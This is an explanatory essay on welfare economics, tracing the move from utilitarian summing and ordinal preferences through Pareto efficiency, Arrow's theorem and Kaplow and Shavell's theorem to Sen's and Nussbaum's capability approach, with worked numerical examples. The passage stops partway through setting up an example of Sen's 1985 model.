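# Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach, Sen's Work and the Foundations of Welfare Economics

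## How welfare economics judges whether people are better off

Welfare economists judge whether one state of a society is better than another for the people who live in it. They assess taxes, trade agreements, roads and health programmes, and debate what "better off" means and what evidence could settle it. In *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter of her book on the capability approach, Robeyns (2017) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's 1996 description of the field as covering "the basis of normative judgements", the groundwork for measuring how good a state of affairs is, and the concepts behind economic policy-making. A normative judgement is about what is good or what someone ought to do, rather than what is the case.

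For most of the past century, economists have judged whether people are better off by looking at their preferences. If Ruth prefers her life after a reform to her life before it, the reform has made her better off. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think that preferences are the wrong thing to look at, or at least far from enough, and that economists should look at what people are actually able to do and be. Their view is called the capability approach. Much of it began as criticism of tools that economists and philosophers built between the 1780s and the 1950s, and it is hard to follow without knowing what those tools do.

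### From summed pleasure to ranked preferences

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out a procedure for judging an act in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He gives a value to each pleasure and pain that the act produces in a person, both at first and later on, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He does this for everyone affected and adds up the results. The best act is the one with the largest total. The moral theory that grew out of this is utilitarianism, and economists came to use "utility" for whatever goes into the sum.

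Economists never quite settled what "utility" means. Arthur Pigou, whose *Economics of Welfare* (1920) was the standard work of the older school, complained that some economists used the word both for the satisfaction a thing gives and for how strongly someone desires it. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he used it only for satisfaction, since people make mistakes and want things that then disappoint them. By then most of his colleagues used it for strength of desire.

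Adding up people's utilities gave economists an argument for redistributing income from rich to poor. Suppose Ruth has an income of 49 and Omar an income of 1, and the pleasure each gets from income equals its square root, so that every extra pound adds less than the one before. Total pleasure is 7 + 1 = 8. If they each had 25 instead, the total would be 5 + 5 = 10. Taking from the rich and giving to the poor therefore raises total utility, as long as the transfer does not shrink production. The London economist Lionel Robbins, who attacked this reasoning in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), reported that the great majority of English economists accepted it as axiomatic.

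Robbins accepted that one person's preferences are a matter of fact. If two economists disagree about whether Omar prefers bread to beer at certain prices, they can ask him, or offer him both and watch. But they have no such test if they disagree about whether Ruth gets more satisfaction from £2,000 than Omar gets from £1,000. Neither Ruth nor Omar can look into the other's mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of lower castes did. People might find this hateful, Robbins wrote, but they could not prove it false. In the example above, if Ruth's pleasure is ten times the square root of her income, the total is 71 when she has 49 and Omar has 1, but only 55 after the equal split, so maximising total pleasure now means leaving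 Omar with 1.

Robbins's conclusion was narrower than many readers thought. He considered it sensible to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and denied only that science could establish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, he explained in 1981 that he regarded comparisons between people as useful and necessary, and had wanted to clarify their status. But most economists stopped making them. Utility became "ordinal", a way of numbering a person's ranking of the options. If Omar ranks three options, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and the numbers 1, 50, 1,000 express his ranking equally well. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, a higher number shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, and nobody can compare Ruth's number with Omar's.

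When economists gave up comparing one person's welfare with another's, they also lost the scientific case for taking from Ruth to feed Omar. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) finds this odd. The natural complaint against utilitarians was that they cared only about total welfare and not about how it was distributed, but the critics of the 1930s instead discarded the information needed to discuss distribution.

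### Pareto efficiency and competitive markets

In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, John Hicks (1939) compared the economist's new problem to reading a temperature from countless thermometers, each built on a different principle. He rejected replacing them with the economist's own thermometer, which he called the way of the prophet and social reformer. He also rejected averaging the readings, because any average needs weights and he saw no reason to choose one set over another.

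Economists can judge a change without weighing one person's gain against another's loss if it makes at least one person better off, by that person's own preferences, and makes nobody worse off. They call such a change a *Pareto improvement*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and they call a state *Pareto efficient* when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The *Pareto principle* is the rule that if everyone prefers one state to another, the preferred state is socially better.

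Suppose Ruth has ten loaves and Omar has ten cheeses, and each scores a basket of food by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of cheeses, a simple way to describe people who want some of each. Both start at zero. If they swap three loaves for three cheeses, Ruth has seven loaves and three cheeses, Omar has the reverse, and both score 21, which is a Pareto improvement. If they swap two more of each, both have five loaves and five cheeses and score 25. Any further change that raises one score lowers the other, so this state is efficient.

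Two theorems, proved in their modern form by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu in 1951, connect efficiency with markets. The first welfare theorem is that a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that everyone takes prices as given, that people always want a little more of something, and that every good or harm people care about has a market. If one loaf trades for one cheese, Ruth will sell five loaves and buy five cheeses, and Omar will do the opposite. Nothing remains unsold, and they reach the efficient state by following only the price.

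Conversely, under the second welfare theorem, a market can bring about any efficient state that a government favours if the government first redistributes the starting holdings. This requires some further conditions, chiefly that people prefer mixtures to extremes. Suppose the government wants Omar to end up with seven loaves and seven cheeses, and Ruth with three of each. It takes four loaves from Ruth, gives them to Omar, and lets the two trade. Ruth swaps three of her remaining six loaves for three cheeses, which gives the result the government wanted. Economists often take the theorem to justify treating efficiency and fairness separately. In practice, though, governments can seldom redistribute holdings without also changing how people work and save.

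Neither theorem gives any reason to move them. Suppose Omar starts with one cheese, and Ruth with ten loaves and the other nine cheeses. The market price is still one for one, so Omar trades half his cheese for half a loaf. Both gain, as his score rises from 0 to 0.25 and hers from 90 to 90.25. The outcome is Pareto efficient because any more food for Omar would have to come from Ruth, making her worse off, yet Omar has only half a loaf and half a cheese to live on. Hicks openly acknowledged that there is an indefinite number of efficient states, which differ in how they distribute wealth. With efficiency as the only test, an economist has no ground for preferring one to another.

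### When some gain and others lose

Hardly any real policy is a Pareto improvement. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 and let in cheap foreign grain, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks proposed versions of a test for such cases. Kaldor counted a change as an improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Hicks counted it as one if the losers could not have paid the gainers enough to give it up.

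Suppose a new road is worth $300 to Ruth and does $200 of harm to Omar. Ruth could pay Omar $250, leaving each of them $50 better off, so the road passes Kaldor's compensation test even if she pays him nothing. Kaldor thought that whether landlords who lose from free trade should actually be compensated was "a political question" on which an economist as such could hardly give an opinion.

The test faces two serious objections, the first of which is moral. If Ruth compensates Omar, the road and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, so the new test is unnecessary. If she doesn't, Omar is $200 worse off, even though she could have compensated him. The test also tends to favour the rich, who can afford to pay more for what they want. Omar may put the harm at only $200 because he is poor and $200 is a lot of money to him.

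Tibor Scitovsky raised the logical objection in 1941, when he showed that the test can approve a change and then approve its reversal. Suppose Ruth and Omar each prefer more food to less, but would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of either. Ruth has two loaves and Omar has one cheese. A reform would give Ruth one loaf and Omar two cheeses. It passes the test because Omar could give Ruth nearly a whole cheese and still have slightly more than he started with, while Ruth would have a loaf and most of a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves. Undoing the reform also passes. Ruth would gain a loaf and could give Omar nearly all of it, leaving him with a cheese and most of a loaf, which he prefers to two cheeses. Cost-benefit analysts, who add up what people would pay for a project and subtract what it costs others, still commonly rely on criteria of this kind, although some now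 give more weight to a poor person's dollar.

Abram Bergson, in 1938, and Paul Samuelson, in 1947, sought something more ambitious, a complete ranking of social states. They expressed it with a *social welfare function*, written W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is a state of society, Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in that state, and W is a rule that combines everyone's utilities into a single value. Suppose Ruth and Omar have utilities of 10 and 2 in state A, and of 6 and 5 in state B. A function that adds their utilities ranks A higher, by 12 to 11, while a function that counts only the worse-off person's utility ranks B higher, by 5 to 2. Choosing between these functions means choosing between ethical views, and the formula makes that choice explicit.

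But if utility is only ordinal, Omar's numbers could as well be 20 and 50, which put B above A for him just as 2 and 5 did. The sum now ranks B higher, by 56 to 30, and the function for the worse-off person now ranks A higher, by 10 to 6, so both rankings have reversed although nobody's preferences have changed. Bergson and Samuelson replied that one could construct suitable utility numbers from people's rankings using principles of fairness. Samuelson showed that this was logically possible, but neither specified the principles in any detail.

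Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could rank options for a society using only individuals' rankings of them. He set conditions that seem mild. The rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers x to y, it must rank x above y. Its ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences may always determine the ranking. Arrow proved that with at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all these conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If Ruth ranks the options x, y, z, Omar ranks them y, z, x, and a third voter ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

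Many economists thought Arrow's theorem had all but ended welfare economics, but Sen thought the problem was how little information Arrow's rules could use. Measuring how strongly each person prefers one state to another does not remove the impossibility if the measurements can't be compared between people. But if an economist can say even just that Omar in one state is worse off than Ruth in another, consistent rules become available, including one that ranks states by how the worst-off person fares. These comparisons need not be precise. Sen gives the example of the burning of Rome, where few people would hesitate to say that Nero gained less than all the other Romans combined lost.

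### Welfarism and the three parts of utilitarianism

Whether economists add up pleasures, look for Pareto improvements or feed utilities into W, they judge a social state only by the utilities of the people in it. Sen calls this view *welfarism*. Robeyns illustrates what it leaves out with two societies that have identical utility levels. In one, laws and customs discriminate against a group, while the other protects equal treatment. Most people would call the second society better, but a welfarist has to call them equally good.

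Sen divides utilitarianism into three claims: welfarism, consequentialism and sum-ranking. Consequentialism is the claim that people should judge actions only by the states of affairs they lead to, and sum-ranking is the claim that they should combine utilities by adding them. A person can accept or reject each claim independently of the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives an example of his that bears on consequentialism. Women tend to live longer than men, largely for biological reasons, so someone who cared only about equal lifespans would have a reason to give men better health care. Sen replies that the unfairness of doing so matters as well as the result.

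Sen objects to sum-ranking with the example of a person whose disability makes it harder to get enjoyment out of income. Suppose Ruth and Omar again have 50 to share, but Omar's disability makes his pleasure only half the square root of his income. The division with the largest total pleasure gives Ruth 40 and Omar 10, so Omar gets less because he is disabled.

The economists of the 1930s and 1940s dropped sum-ranking because they had given up comparing utilities between people. They kept welfarism, but with less information about utility than Bentham had used. Sen's and Nussbaum's proposals mainly challenge welfarism.

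### Functionings and capabilities

An economist who agrees to compare people must still decide what to compare. Sen's lecture mentions several candidates besides utility, such as incomes and the general-purpose resources that the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods. Sen's own answer starts from the fact that people differ in what they can do with the same things. A bicycle gives most people a way of getting about, but not a person without legs, even one who finds it delightful. A person with legs and a person without them may own the same bicycle and get the same pleasure from it, so comparing their commodities or their pleasure would not reveal that one of them still cannot get to work.

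A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, travelling to work or voting. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and cannot get there. She lacks the capability to vote. Someone who lives near the polling station and could vote safely, but stays at home, has the capability without the functioning.

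Amartya Sen, born in India in 1933, is an economist and philosopher who won the 1998 Nobel prize in economics for his work on welfare economics. He introduced the idea of capability in a 1979 lecture called "Equality of What?". Martha Nussbaum, born in New York in 1947, is a philosopher who began from Aristotle's account of human flourishing and then developed her own theory. In her theory, justice requires a government to secure for every person at least a minimum level of ten central capabilities.

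## The case for judging welfare by people's own preferences

Most welfare economists still judge how well off people are by what those people prefer. One reason is that people usually know their own lives best. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else could. Suppose a council can give Omar either a gym pass that costs £40 or £40 in cash. If he would pay only £10 for the pass, the cash is worth £30 more to him. If he would pay £60 for it, he can buy it with the cash. In his own judgment he never does worse with the cash, and the council doesn't have to find out what he likes. The argument is strongest for things people buy often and understand well, and weaker for medicines and pensions, where a doctor or an actuary may know better than Omar what he will regret.

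Officials who set people's preferences aside also have to replace them with something, which may well be their own taste. Ruth spends her spare money on opera and Omar spends his on fishing. If an official thinks opera is the better pastime and spends public money accordingly, Omar can fairly ask why the official's taste should count for more than his. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard specialists in law and economics, build their case on this point in *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003). They hold that policy should depend only on people's well-being, and that well-being depends on what matters to the people themselves, whatever an analyst thinks they ought to value. This includes aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people and even a taste for fairness. If Ruth cares whether Omar can vote, her concern counts as much as it matters to her.

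Economists can also find evidence of people's preferences. Samuelson proposed in 1938 that they should work from what people buy. Suppose bread costs £1, cheese costs £2, and Ruth spends £10 on six loaves and two cheeses. She could have bought two loaves and four cheeses for the same money, so she seems to prefer the basket she chose. If she later buys the second basket when she could have afforded the first, then either her tastes have changed or her choices do not express a settled preference. An economist can check for such reversals using only prices and her purchases.

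Economists can even use people's choices to value things that are not sold, such as safety. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra £500 a year for a job that is expected to kill one more of them each year. Together they have accepted £5 million for one expected death. A regulation that saves two lives a year then has annual benefits of £10 million, so it is worth having at an annual cost of £8 million but not £12 million. An official who works from a list of separate goods, such as health, education and political freedom, cannot tell whether the regulation is worthwhile until someone decides how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. But the £5 million figure may be misleading, because some of the workers may not know the risk and others may have taken the only job in town.

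### Informed preferences and malicious ones

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to keep people's own preferences as the standard while allowing for mistakes. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), he separates a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, after the most careful reasoning, and in a state of mind suited to rational choice. If Omar drinks from a well without knowing that the water carries cholera, he manifestly prefers to drink, but his true preference is not to. A council that closes the well therefore satisfies his true preference without ranking his way of life below another.

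Harsanyi also leaves out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Suppose Ruth would pay £50 to see Omar humiliated and Omar would pay £40 to avoid it. Simply comparing these amounts would favour humiliating him. Harsanyi argues that utilitarians take account of people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards Ruth gives nobody a reason to help her hurt Omar.

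These refinements create problems. An economist can watch what Omar drinks, but not what he would drink if he knew everything relevant, so someone has to judge. That is easy in the cholera case, but much harder if Omar is devout and an official suspects that he would lose his faith if he were better informed. To leave out malice, the analyst has to look at what each preference is about as well as at the utility numbers. Kind preferences are a problem too. If two patients need the same hospital bed equally, and one of them has ten friends who want her to recover, a sum of everyone's informed preferences gives her the bed because she is popular. Not every defender of preferences follows Harsanyi in excluding some of them. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002) explain in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?* that Kaplow and Shavell want economists to take account of all preferences about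 the legal system, whatever their content.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

A government could still compromise by giving preferences a great deal of weight while also giving some weight to justice, or to what people are able to do, for its own sake. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that such a compromise can conflict with unanimous preferences. If a rule gives any independent weight to something other than utilities, and is continuous in a sense explained below, then in some possible cases it ranks one state above another even though everyone prefers the second.

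Suppose Ruth and Omar live in a town that is deciding whether to keep its polling station. Having the station is worth exactly £300 to each of them, so by their own preferences they would be equally well off if the town closed it and gave them £300 each. Suppose also that a rule gives one point for each pound they gain and 100 points for each person who is able to vote. Keeping the station scores 300 + 300 + 200 = 800, while closing it and paying them scores 600.

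Suppose the town raises the refund to £310. Ruth and Omar both prefer this to keeping the station, because each gets £10 more than the station is worth to them. But the rule gives the refund only 620 points, so it still ranks the station higher, against the wishes of everyone in the town.

The general proof has the same steps. F(x) is the score a rule gives to state x, and Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in that state.

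1. If F depends on anything besides utilities, there must be two states x and y in which everyone has the same utility, so that Uᵢ(x) = Uᵢ(y) for every person i, but F(x) is higher than F(y).
2. Take state y and give every person a small extra amount, ε, of some good that they all want more of. Call the result y′. Everyone is better off in y′ than in y, and therefore better off than in x.
3. Suppose F is continuous in that good, which means that a small enough change in the amount of the good changes the score by as little as one likes. Then for a small enough ε, the score of y′ is still below F(x).
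4. So everyone prefers y′ to x, and F ranks x above y′. This violates the Pareto principle.

Making the extra weight smaller does not solve the problem. If the rule adds only one point for each person who can vote, and the refund is £300.50 for each resident, keeping the station scores 602 and closing it scores 601, though both residents would rather have the money.

In a later reply under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) list the view that social decisions should focus on people's capabilities instead of their utilities among the positions the theorem covers. A capability theorist can respond by rejecting the Pareto principle in such cases, for example because Ruth and Omar may value the vote so little only because they have never had much say in anything. That response needs an argument that their preferences are a poor guide to their good, which the theorem neither supplies nor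 refutes. But the theorem does rule out counting capabilities for their own sake while never overriding a unanimous preference.

Kaplow and Shavell support this argument with cases in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose each person in a society injures others as often as others injure them. Under a negligence rule, people pay for the harm they do only if they were careless, while under strict liability they always pay. Suppose strict liability also discourages people from doing risky things too often, and so cuts each person's yearly losses from £100 to £90. Someone who believes that only wrongdoers should pay will favour the negligence rule, which leaves everyone £10 a year worse off. Kaplow and Shavell ask to whom this is fair. They accept that such symmetrical cases hardly ever occur, but argue that the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative both require people to test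 a principle as if they were in one.

### What the theorem assumes

Howard Chang, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has been the theorem's most persistent critic. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, shows that it fails without continuity. For example, a rule could add up utilities and use access to voting only as a tiebreaker. It would rank the polling station above a £300 refund, because the utilities are equal and the station lets people vote, but it would rank a £300.01 refund above the station, because the refund then gives more total utility. This rule counts something besides utility but never goes against a unanimous preference.

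A rule that counts capabilities only when utilities are exactly equal offers little to anyone who cares about capabilities. Kaplow and Shavell think that no sensible moral theory could work this way. If unfairness counts in full when people receive exactly enough money to make up for it, they argue, it must still count for something when each of them receives a tiny fraction of a cent more.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept that the theorem's proof is valid for a single society in which each person has one fixed set of preferences. But social choice theorists use "welfarism" in a stronger sense, which requires the same formula for combining utilities whatever preferences people have, and so in every society. Suppose a rule adds up utilities in Ruth's town, but in the next town it counts a disabled resident's utility twice because he is disabled. Within each town the rule depends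 only on utilities, and it never ranks a state above one that everyone there prefers. But its formula differs between the towns because of the resident's disability, which is not a fact about utility. The theorem does not exclude such a rule without further assumptions about consistency.

Kaplow and Shavell agree, but reply that this makes no difference to their purpose. People who care about fairness want it to affect decisions within their own society, and would not be satisfied if every society were welfarist internally. The same is true of most uses of capability. Someone who says that Ruth's town is better with a polling station than without one, although the residents are equally satisfied either way, is comparing two states of the same town, so the theorem applies. Fleurbaey and colleagues' point does help theorists who would use facts about people's disabilities or needs to decide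 how much weight each person's utility gets, and would then look only at utilities.

### Two readers and one book

Thirty years earlier, Sen had found a clash between the Pareto principle and another value that utilities do not capture, personal liberty. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. He turns this into a very weak condition, which requires that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, whichever they prefer. He then shows that if people may have any preferences at all, no rule for social choice can always meet this condition, respect the Pareto principle, and find a best option.

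Sen's example has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which can go to either of them or to nobody. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, to broaden the prude's mind, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the prude should decide, and he prefers that nobody reads it. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man should decide, and he prefers to read it. Respecting their liberty therefore ranks the lewd man reading it first, nobody reading it second and the prude reading it last. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle the last option is better than the first. The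 ranking is circular, so whichever option society picks, another ranks above it.

Sen took this as a reason to doubt that the Pareto principle always holds, because people can have strong preferences about other people's private lives. Kaplow and Shavell faced a similar clash but kept the Pareto principle and gave up the independent value, and logic alone can't show which response is right.

One reply to Sen is that the two men can agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd man won't, since both prefer this to what would otherwise happen. On Chang's account, people have a right to the fair outcome but may waive it, so a rule should start from that outcome and depart from it only when everyone agrees. Here the fair outcome is that the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't. Both would rather the prude read it, so the prude waives his right not to. But if the lewd man could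 not read the book at all, perhaps because he didn't know the language, the prude would have no reason to waive his right. So whether "the prude reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it" depends on whether a third option, the lewd man reading it, is available. Kaplow and Shavell call this dependence absurd. Chang thinks it follows from taking waivable rights seriously, and he seems right about bargains at least, since what people will agree to depends on what happens if they refuse.

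Sen objects that someone would have to enforce the deal. An official would need to check that the prude is really reading at home and that the lewd man is not, and a society that did this would hardly be liberal.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and later Robert Sugden argued that Sen had misdescribed liberty. On their view, a right to choose your own reading lets you settle one feature of the world, rather than fix how society ranks a pair of options, and any social choice concerns only what is left. This removes the circle, since each man decides for himself. The prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it. But both would still have preferred the prude to read it, so the result is not Pareto efficient. Sen's conflict between liberty and Pareto efficiency therefore remains, though it no longer makes the social ranking incoherent.

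Another solution is to count only people's preferences about their own lives. Then neither the prude's wish to keep the book from the lewd man nor the lewd man's wish to educate the prude counts, so no unanimous preference remains to conflict with liberty. This goes further than Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, since the lewd man bears the prude no ill will. It also means giving up the claim that economists should take people's preferences as they find them.

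### What defenders concede

Kaplow and Shavell say that in practice people will rarely, if ever, unanimously prefer one of two policies under serious discussion. They use the Pareto principle to test other principles. To choose between real policies, a welfarist also needs a way to weigh one person's gains against another's losses, and Kaplow and Shavell do not offer one. They write that their thesis is compatible with any coherent way of combining people's well-being, so a welfarist who adds up utilities and one who looks only at the worst-off person can both accept it.

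Defenders also claim less for cost-benefit analysis than its critics often suppose. Hoffman and O'Shea report that the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend it as a "decision procedure" that tends to promote good outcomes overall, not as a direct measure of a project's moral worth. The scholar Lewis Kornhauser thinks cost-benefit analysis should not be treated as a moral criterion at all.

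The main difficulty, as with Kaldor's compensation test, is that richer people can pay more for what they want. Suppose a town can build a clinic near Ruth or near Omar. Ruth earns £100,000 a year and would pay £1,000 to have it close by. Omar earns £10,000 and would pay £200. Comparing these sums puts the clinic near Ruth, although Omar would pay 2% of his income and she would pay only 1% of hers. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to a person's income, each of Omar's pounds should count ten times as much as one of Ruth's. His £200 then counts as £2,000 against her £1,000, so the clinic goes near him.

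To choose that weight, an economist has to compare Ruth's welfare with Omar's, which Robbins said science could not do. But anyone who leaves the pounds unweighted and reads the result as a measure of total welfare is also making a comparison, by assuming that a pound matters as much to Ruth as to Omar. That assumption is less plausible than most weights one might choose. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) argue that, compared with the usual unweighted method, all the current alternatives tend to move policy away from the interests of richer groups. Adler himself came to think that economists could track social welfare better with methods other than cost-benefit analysis.

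Kaplow and Shavell think governments can usually deal with distribution best through taxes and transfers. A town could then put the clinic where people will pay most for it, and help Omar through the tax system. This division of labour is reasonable if the government actually makes the transfers, but otherwise Omar loses the clinic and receives nothing in return.

People may also have preferences about how the government makes decisions. Hoffman and O'Shea review psychological studies which suggest that, in some cases, people do not want legal decisions made on economic grounds. An economist who counts every preference has to count this one too, even when it conflicts with her own methods.

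The concession by Kaplow and Shavell that matters most for Sen and Nussbaum is that little of their analysis depends on defining well-being by what people themselves value. Someone with a different account of well-being can substitute it, and Kaplow and Shavell's main arguments then imply that policy should depend only on well-being in that sense. An economist who thinks that well-being consists in what people are able to do and be could accept this. She would deny that Ruth and Omar are as well off with £300 as with a polling station, so the tie that the theorem starts from would not exist. She would still have to explain why they are wrong about their own lives when both would take the £310.

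## Sen's case for judging welfare by what people can do and be

Sen starts from the claim that people's satisfaction is one fact about how well off they are and that other facts count too, so he does not have to show that Ruth and Omar are wrong about their own lives. In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what egalitarians should want people to have in equal amounts. He argued that none of marginal utility, total utility and Rawls's list of goods is enough, even in combination with the others.

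### Equal utility

Utilitarians can call themselves egalitarians of a sort, because the division of income with the largest total pleasure is the one at which the next pound would please everyone equally. If everyone enjoys income in the same way, this division also makes them equally happy. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since the equality of happiness disappears once people differ, as when Omar's disability left him with 10 and Ruth with 40.

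A utilitarian could adjust the utility numbers until Omar's pounds counted for more. But the numbers would then reflect what the economist already thought Omar was owed, and no longer measure his pleasure. Maximising the total would only mean doing what is right, so nobody could disagree with it.

Someone who cares about Omar's low total might prefer a rule called *leximin*, which ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person, settles ties by the second worst-off, and so on. This rule helps Omar, but it ignores the size of gains and losses. It ranks utilities of (3, 2) above (10, 1), just as it ranks them above (4, 1). It also ignores how many people lose. An obvious fix is to let the worst-off person's interests override those of one better-off person, but not those of many.

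Sen had proved that this repair fails if the rule must rank all states consistently whatever utilities people have. Suppose Omar, Ruth and a neighbour have utilities of 1, 10 and 10. A move to 1.5, 5 and 10 hurts only Ruth, and a further move to 2, 5 and 5 hurts only the neighbour, so the repaired rule ranks each move as an improvement. To be consistent, it must also rank the two moves together as an improvement, which lets Omar's gain of 1 override losses of 5 to each of two people. A longer chain of moves would let his gain override such losses to a million people.

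Combining leximin with utilitarianism would make both less extreme, but the combination would still count only utility. Rawls had objected that utilitarians must give weight to the pleasure some people take in oppressing others, which he considered wrong in itself. Sen thinks a much weaker claim is enough to reject welfarism. If this pleasure counts even slightly less than an equally strong pleasure from food, then the source of a pleasure matters and welfarism is false. By that standard, Harsanyi had already abandoned welfarism when he excluded malicious preferences. Some claims are also not about well-being. A woman who asks for the same pay as the men she works with may simply mean that she does the same work.

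### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), had also refused to measure people's advantage by utility. He compared their *primary goods*, the things he presumed every rational person wants. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, list five groups of them: basic liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers of offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect. Liberties take priority, and under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities in the other goods are unjust unless they benefit the people who have least.

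Rawls's proposal to judge people's advantage by their primary goods avoids a problem with leximin, which would give extra income to a man who needs champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with a sandwich and beer. Rawls held that people are responsible for their own tastes. But his proposal also gives a disabled man nothing extra for his disability, since he may have the same primary goods as anyone else. Rawls thought such hard cases could distract people's moral judgment by arousing pity. Sen replied that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

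Sen also argued that the difficulty extended beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, where they live, the work they do and even their body size. Rawls treated goods themselves as the advantage, rather than what goods do for people, and Sen called this a kind of fetishism.

Rawls answered in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that he was assuming everyone has the capacities needed to take part in society over a complete life. He left illness and accident to the legislature, which can find out how common they are and what treatment costs. This division of work is sensible for a broken leg, but it leaves lifelong disability outside the main theory. Legislators who allocate money by need also require a measure of need, and primary goods can't provide one because a sick person and a healthy person may have the same amount of them.

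Sen's central case resembles the bicycle example but tests all the rival measures at once. Omar cannot walk, yet he has the same income and rights as Ruth and is just as happy, perhaps because he expects a reward in the next life. Extra money would please him less than her. He therefore has no claim on grounds of marginal utility, total utility or primary goods. If he should still have help getting about, there must be another justification. Sen proposed that it is the lack of a "basic capability", such as the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs or take part in the life of the community.

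Omar may be cheerful and still prefer being able to get about, so a defender of preferences can fairly say that a wheelchair would make him better off by his own ranking. But a new coat would also make Ruth better off by hers, and neither ranking compares one person with the other. To say that Omar's claim is stronger, an economist has to compare the two of them, and in this case a comparison of their happiness shows no difference.

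Sen claimed less for capability than many later readers assumed. He called it a partial guide to the part of morality concerned with equality, and he thought the weights on different capabilities would depend on the culture. Using capability as the measure of welfare also leaves open how it should be distributed. A government could equalise it, maximise its total or give priority to whoever has least, just as it could with utility.

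### What stands between goods and lives

A *conversion factor* is a feature of a person or their setting that affects how far the person can turn goods into functionings. A wheelchair gives Omar mobility on level pavements but much less in a town of high kerbs and steep hills, and it doesn't help him travel by bus if the driver won't stop for him. Robeyns sorts conversion factors into personal ones, such as the condition of Omar's legs; social ones, such as the driver's attitude; and environmental ones, such as the hills. A government can often change social and environmental factors more easily than personal ones.

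The same amount of food can also nourish people differently. Suppose Ruth and Omar each receive 2,400 calories a day. Ruth sits at a desk and needs 2,000, while Omar lays bricks and needs 3,200, so she is well nourished and he loses weight. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen also mentions age, pregnancy, intestinal parasites, access to doctors and knowledge about nutrition as factors that affect nourishment. A woman with parasites may gain more from a course of tablets than from a larger ration.

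Disability often reduces income and raises the cost of living. Economists call these effects the "earnings handicap" and the "conversion handicap", as Mahal (2024) does for India. A benefit that replaces lost wages deals only with the earnings handicap. Sen later cited British figures from the economist Wiebke Kuklys, which showed that 17.9% of the whole population was poor when judged by income, against 23.1% of people in families with a disabled member. After Kuklys allowed for the extra income such families need, their figure rose to 47.4%. Judging by income alone would therefore have missed about half of the people in these families whom Kuklys counted as poor.

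### The model of 1985

Sen put this into symbols in *Commodities and Capabilities*, and Basu and López-Calva set out his notation. It relates the goods a person has to the life she can lead.

- x is a bundle of goods, such as food and bus tickets.
- c(x) is the list of that bundle's characteristics, the properties that make the goods useful, such as the calories in the food. The function c is the same for everyone.
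- f is a way of using those characteristics. The person chooses it from F, the ways of using things that are open to her, and this is where conversion factors come in.
- b = f(c(x)) is the list of functionings that results, the things she manages to do and be.
- X is the set of all the bundles she could get, and Q is her capability set, the set of all the b within her reach: Q = {b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X}.

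Suppose Ruth and Omar each have £70 a week. Omar uses a wheelchair, and the buses in their town have two steps at the door. Each of them needs 2,000 calories a day, and a pound buys 400, so eating properly costs £5 a day. A bus ride costs £3.50 and a taxi ride £7. For simplicity, we consider only two functionings, days well fed and trips made.

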